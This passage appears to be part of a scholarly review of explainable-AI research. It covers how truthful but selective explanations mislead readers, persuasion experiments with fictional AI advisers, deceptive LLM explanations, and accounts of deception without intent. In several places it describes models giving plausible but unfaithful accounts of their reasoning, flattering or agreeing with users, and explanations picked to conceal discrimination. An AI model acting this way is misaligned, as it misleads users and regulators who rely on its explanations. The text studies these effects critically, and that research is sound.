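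In one sense, the true mechanism is never in doubt. Anyone can read the hand-built XOR network's four formulas, and "it uses both pairs of units" is a complete and correct account. The ambiguity arises when someone asks for a shorter account and there is no single best way to shorten it. A realist can accept this, but then has to stop hoping that every true mechanism has a short description.

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to be useful for a purpose. The paper is sympathetic to this view but warns that a measure of usefulness can also produce false positives if researchers don't compare the results with a null model.

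The purpose also has to be specific. Both pairs of units are equally useful for predicting the XOR network's answers, but an engineer who switches off u and v to disable the network will find that it works exactly as before. Once the pragmatist specifies the engineer's purpose, that purpose determines which questions distinguish the circuits.

### One of many, presented as the mechanism

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit should no longer count as "the" mechanism behind a task, only as one of many possible ways for the model to do it. For example, "u and v are sufficient to compute XOR" is true, but "the network computes XOR with u and v" also suggests that nothing else in the network can compute it.

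The stronger wording is harmless if every explanation that fits gives the same answer to the reader's question. All six circuits predict the same network output for each input, but they differ in what they predict when someone switches off u. A reader who asks about that and sees only one circuit may form a false belief. The researcher may not know the other circuits exist, since a single run of a search method usually returns only one.

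*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. This is easy with six circuits but not with thousands, and a long list would be about as hard to read as the network. A more practical report could give one circuit as an example and state which conclusions held in repeated searches and which didn't. A single disagreement shows that the question is still open, though agreement across twenty searches doesn't prove that every fitting explanation agrees.

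The problem is more serious when a company files an explanation with a regulator, the case that *Explanation Multiplicity* examines. Suppose one circuit suggests that a lender's network ignores applicants' postcodes, and another, equally faithful one suggests that it uses them. Testing the network with a different postcode could distinguish between the two, but if the lender files only the first, the regulator will have no reason to ask for that test.

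## What do readers infer, and can an explanation deceive without a deceiver?

If a lender files only the circuit that ignores postcodes, the regulator will probably assume that no other circuit fits, even though the lender never claimed this. Readers add assumptions like this to almost any explanation, so they can form a false belief even when everything they are shown is true. In Sullivan's framework, the user-facing explanation is the last of five parts, but it is usually the only one readers see.

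### What readers add to the words

The philosopher Paul Grice studied how people communicate more than their words literally mean. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. It contains no criticism, but readers will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

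Readers work out an implicature by assuming that the writer is cooperative, which includes telling the truth, staying relevant and giving enough information. The professor knows how good the student is at philosophy and knows that the employer wants to find out, so the omission makes sense only if the professor would rather not answer. Because the criticism is only implied, the professor could cancel it without contradiction by adding that the student is also excellent at philosophy.

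Loan applicants can reason in the same way. The lender advised one applicant to pay off 5,000 of debt but didn't mention the 30-point penalty for belonging to an ethnic minority. That applicant will probably conclude that debt was the main problem, because a cooperative lender would surely have mentioned such a penalty.

This reasoning is less reliable when a program writes the explanation. Suppose an engineer sets LIME to show three words, and the four most influential words in an email have weights of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. LIME leaves out the fourth word because of the limit, although it matters almost as much as the third. A reader who treats the list as if a person had written it will think the writer judged the fourth word unimportant.

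Readers may also draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a network. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that why a system refused someone credit is a different question from why that person isn't creditworthy. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) warns that people mistake learned correlations for causes and apply the explanation of one decision to other decisions, but doesn't test whether they do.

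In a hypothetical example from Martens and colleagues, a judge learns that the most important features in a model's prediction about a defendant were unstable employment, a lack of community support and a criminal record. The judge rejects a plea agreement, even though the model predicted a low risk of reoffending. The judge has mistaken the features that mattered to the prediction for reasons to expect another crime.

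### Human reasons behind highlighted words

In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as having emotions and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people do the same with explanations of AI systems. They call this social attribution.

Their main example is a system in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the highlights as faithful because the other words can't reach the predictor. A reader will naturally assume that the selector picked out the important words and that the predictor then weighed them.

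The selector may have already made the decision before the predictor receives any text. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long review of a book holder that contains both praise and complaints. The selector passes on only the word "nice", so the predictor will almost certainly label the review positive. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but it doesn't show the reader how the system weighed the complaints.

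The selector could even encode the decision in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, it was right 69.1 percent of the time for one system and 54.2 percent for another, compared with 50 percent by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used such a code. The positions might also carry some information for other reasons, such as reviewers putting their verdict at the end.

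Readers could reasonably interpret a highlight in several ways, some of which conflict. As a summary, it would mean that the system chose the words before deciding and that they contain everything it needed. As evidence, it would mean that the system decided first and then looked for words to support the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two-part system doesn't guarantee that either interpretation is correct. They propose having the predictor decide from the full text, then finding words that produce the same decision on their own. Readers can then correctly treat the highlight as evidence, but not as a complete account of what influenced the decision.

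*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* makes a related distinction between evidence, such as a set of highlighted words, and its interpretation. According to this framework, evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. If so, checking that a highlight is accurate is not enough, because the same highlight can support a true or a false interpretation.

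### Clean pictures and cryptic numbers

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps. The maps came from three networks, each applied to the same 20 images of clothing, animals and vehicles. The first network had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs some of the activations. The students didn't know which network a map came from.

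They rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

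The students put the most trust in a network that was about ten percentage points less accurate than the one they trusted least. They called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praised the third network's maps for matching the object. Yet the maps for clothing were about equally faithful for all three networks, scoring 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 in a test that removes the pixels a map marks. The maps for animals and vehicles scored 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24.

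The extra trust was partly justified. On clothing images altered to fool the networks, the third network was right 66.8 percent of the time and the ordinary one only 9.5 percent. The students also rated single classifications, so they didn't have to judge which network was more accurate overall. But they had no information about the networks' accuracy, either overall or on altered images, and a tidy picture was enough to raise their trust by more than a full point.

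People can also trust an explanation because they don't understand it. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) discuss an experiment in which participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in plain language, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed its Q-values, which estimate how good each available action is. Nobody told the participants what these numbers were.

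The researchers had included the numbers only for comparison and didn't expect them to impress anyone. Participants with a background in AI found the third robot the hardest to understand but still thought it more intelligent, because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. Many also expected to use the numbers later to diagnose problems, although Q-values don't show why one action is better than another. Participants without that background took the fact that they couldn't understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. The numbers were genuine, and the false belief came entirely from how people interpreted them.

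### Changing minds with true statements

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether such habits can work against people's interests. They showed 50 participants maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, received a recommendation from a fictional AI adviser and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, as it might be if a shop owner had paid to have traffic sent past the shop.

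One adviser's explanation was entirely truthful but overwhelmed participants with general remarks about topics such as topography and traffic signals. Another adviser compared its route only with slower ones, omitting faster alternatives. Both changed participants' minds more than 43 percent of the time. An adviser that discussed formulas for travel time did so 15 percent of the time, and one that flattered participants' taste did so 18 percent of the time.

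The comparison with slower routes relied on an implicature. "This route is faster than those two" can be true of a mediocre route, but in a recommendation it suggests that nothing better is available. Participants could have checked this because the map showed the travel times. Like Guo's Tube passengers, some apparently gave the presentation more weight than the travel times.

The study's finding that 88 percent of participants changed their minds is less striking than it sounds, because one change in the whole experiment was enough to count. If someone had a 20 percent chance of changing their mind on each of ten maps, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The success rates for each adviser are more informative. Participants' choice of which adviser to install in their car is also informative, since 78 percent chose one of the two most persuasive.

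Masters and colleagues also tried an adviser that still recommended the wrong route but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It changed minds only 10.7 percent of the time. This adviser differed from the others in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether the missing explanation or the table was responsible. None of the advisers explained a real network. The study shows that the style of an explanation can change decisions, but it doesn't measure what participants believed about how the advisers worked.

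### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 statements were. Participants then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. For each participant, some of the feedback was honest and some was wrong.

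Wrong verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and false explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Participants found explanations less credible when they didn't logically support their conclusion. That gives readers some protection against invalid arguments, but a valid argument from a false premise can still lead them to a false conclusion. Participants who tended to think carefully or trusted AI less weren't reliably protected either.

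These explanations were about the statements, not about how the AI system reached its verdict. But people often use a model's account of its own answer to understand both the subject and how the model reached that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found such accounts persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They suggest several causes, including training that rewards coherent and helpful text and models' tendency to agree with their users.

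Highlighted words don't necessarily have the same effect. In Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, 70 participants judged 25 short news items as true or fake, before and after seeing a classifier's advice, which was wrong for 10 of the items. Their final answers matched the wrong advice in 60.7 percent of cases when they saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence, and in 61.4 percent when they also saw SHAP highlights.

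The highlights clearly didn't help people notice the errors, though a difference of 0.7 points is no evidence that they did harm. Participants' confidence in their answers rose by 8.1 points with the highlights and by 5.1 without them, although their final accuracy was no better. Yao mentions a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists sometimes trusted SHAP and another explanation tool too much and misused them.

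### Do caveats correct the false belief?

In Grice's terms, a caveat cancels an implied meaning. Yao tested a caveat alongside highlights that participants uncovered a few at a time. In it, Yao warned that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events, and advised participants to treat the model as one input among others.

Participants' final answers matched wrong advice in 52.1 percent of cases with the caveat and 58.6 percent without it. This difference may not be due to the caveat, because participants in the caveat condition had agreed with the classifier less often even before they saw its advice. A fairer comparison leaves out the cases where participants already agreed. The table gives approximate rates calculated from the thesis's counts.

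| How often participants who disagreed at first adopted the advice | Without the caveat | With the caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 35% | 37% |
| Correct advice | 72% | 53% |

By this measure, the caveat did not reduce how often people adopted wrong advice, and it may have made them less likely to adopt correct advice. Neither result is conclusive, since each condition had only 140 cases of wrong advice and Yao's statistical model is compatible with no effect in both rows.

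The caveat also didn't address what participants might have believed about the highlights. Knowing that a classifier struggles with satire doesn't tell readers whether the highlighted words caused its prediction or merely accompanied it. To cancel a false implication, a caveat has to contradict it specifically, for example by stating that the list leaves out other words that mattered almost as much. Error nodes do something similar in attribution graphs by marking where the explanation is incomplete.

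Other ways of warning readers have had mixed results. Yao reports that, in a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing a model's confidence helped people tell its more certain predictions from its less certain ones, but didn't automatically improve the decisions they made with it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI advice, but participants liked these interfaces less.

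All of this evidence is about whether people follow advice too readily. A reader might reject wrong advice because of a caveat but still misunderstand how the network works, or might understand the network better and still follow the advice. An experiment on the false belief itself would have to ask readers to predict what the network would do if, say, someone removed a word that the explanation left out. Comparing their predictions with and without the caveat would show whether it corrected the belief.

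### Does deception require intent?

The traditional view in philosophy is that deception requires an intention to mislead. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake misleads the stranger but doesn't deceive them. This view fits the way people assign blame, and it implies that the researchers who showed Q-values in good faith deceived nobody.

Some accounts of deception don't require intent, because that condition is hard to apply to machines. Peter Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. The definition is useful for assessing risk because deception can cause the same harm with or without intent. For example, a gambler who loses money to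 a bluffing computer loses the same amount whether or not the computer intended to deceive.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* adds that such behaviour leaves open whether deception explains it. A language model may give a false account of its arithmetic because it learned from human descriptions of arithmetic. It could also, in principle, give that account because the account would mislead the user. The words could be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart would require evidence about the mechanism.

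Biology suggests another account of deception that doesn't require intent. Bee orchids attract male bees with flowers that resemble female bees. The plant intends nothing, but the resemblance spread because it fooled bees into pollinating the flowers. On this functional account, a signal is deceptive if it exists or persists because it misleads. Causing a false belief is not enough. A stick that looks like a snake may frighten a walker, but it isn't deceptive in this sense, since misleading people is not why it has that shape.

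Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, uses "deception" to describe AI explanations that mislead people, whether or not anyone intended it. In a taxonomy, Tekkesinoglu attributes unintentional deception to the limits of explanation methods and to human factors, and divides intentional deception into fabrication, concealment and manipulation. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) confirmed in an experiment with 200 participants that deliberately falsified explanations can fool readers.

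Tekkesinoglu also describes a grey area, defined by degrees of intent and action, in which people know a method's limitations and ignore or exploit them. This is probably the most useful part of the taxonomy, because a company can mislead its customers just by noticing a convenient misunderstanding and not correcting it, even if it invents nothing and doesn't want them to believe something false.

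### Picking the most reassuring explanation

When several explanations fit equally well, someone has to choose which one readers see. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. The bank withholds another correct explanation, that it would have approved the loan if she had been a man.

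Selection can mislead a regulator even if every explanation is true. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a bank's network uses gender. If it does, half of the equally good explanations for each refusal mention gender, and if it doesn't, none do. The bank publishes an explanation that doesn't mention gender. If the bank chose it at random, the regulator should lower the estimate to

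0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

After five such explanations for different refusals, the estimate should fall to 1/33, or about 3 percent. But if the bank always picks an explanation without gender, the regulator would have seen five harmless explanations whether or not it discriminates against women, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. A regulator who doesn't know how the bank chooses will be far too confident that it treats women fairly.

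A bank that discards the other explanations to hide its use of gender is deceptive in the strict sense. The case is less clear if a developer only wants to reassure customers, finds several explanations that fit and picks the one that sounds best, because she may sincerely believe it.

One way to judge her choice is to ask whether she would have made it if readers had known about the alternatives. If she would gladly have published the alternatives too, she was only looking for a clear example. If her explanation would have been useless to her once readers saw them, she was relying on readers not knowing, which comes close to deception even if she never thought of it that way.

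She might also suspect that the alternatives look worse and decide not to check. She then isn't trying to give readers any particular false belief, so on the traditional view she doesn't deceive anyone. Masters and colleagues use an account of dishonesty that lists, in order of increasing blame, half-truths, withholding information, bullshit and lies. Her behavior is similar to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A developer who avoids finding out also falls into Tekkesinoglu's grey area, and is more to blame than one who made an honest mistake.

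Regulators can reduce the problem without proving anyone's motives. They could require a company to commit in advance to a rule for choosing explanations, such as always publishing the one with the fewest features and breaking ties at random. A published explanation would then be evidence again, because the company could no longer choose it for its effect. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals that would make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators beforehand.

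### A method that spreads because it looks convincing

People often choose between explanation methods without being able to tell which is more faithful. Suppose 500 engineers use a faithful method with noisy maps and another 500 use a less faithful one with clean maps. If 20 percent of those using the noisy method switch each year because they find the clean maps easier to read, only about 164 will still be using it after five years. The less faithful method spreads even though neither the engineers nor the inventors want to mislead anyone.

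There is no deception here by the traditional standard. Under the functional account, the answer depends on why the clean maps spread. If engineers would have liked the maps just as much knowing they were less faithful, perhaps because they only wanted an illustration for a slide, the false belief was a side effect. If engineers would have abandoned the maps on learning this, the method succeeded because engineers were mistaken about what it shows, much as the orchid succeeds because the bee is mistaken.

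Real methods probably spread for both reasons. There is no record, for example, of how many users of guided backpropagation would have stopped using it had they known about the 2018 tests, and researchers dispute what those tests show about it. The functional account therefore gives a clear definition, but applying it requires evidence about users' reasons that researchers seldom collect.

Training can apply the same kind of selection to a language model's explanations, and much faster. If people reward explanations that sound right, training will favour them whether or not they match the model's computation. A reader wants to understand the decision, but a system trained for plausibility produces whatever makes the decision look justified. Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal for this reason, and they consider pursuing it an ethical issue even though the original motive may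 only be to make explanations easier to accept.

An explanation that misleads by accident can also be used later to deceive on purpose. Ehsan and Riedl distinguish pitfalls, which are unintended harmful effects, from dark patterns, which designers create to trick users, and they warn that someone who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. For example, the researchers who displayed Q-values didn't know that unexplained numbers would make a robot seem intelligent. If a company read their results and displayed such numbers to win customers' trust, it would be deceiving them with the same kind of display. Ehsan and Riedl don't accept a lack of intent as an excuse either. They expect designers to look for these effects by testing explanations on the people who will read them.
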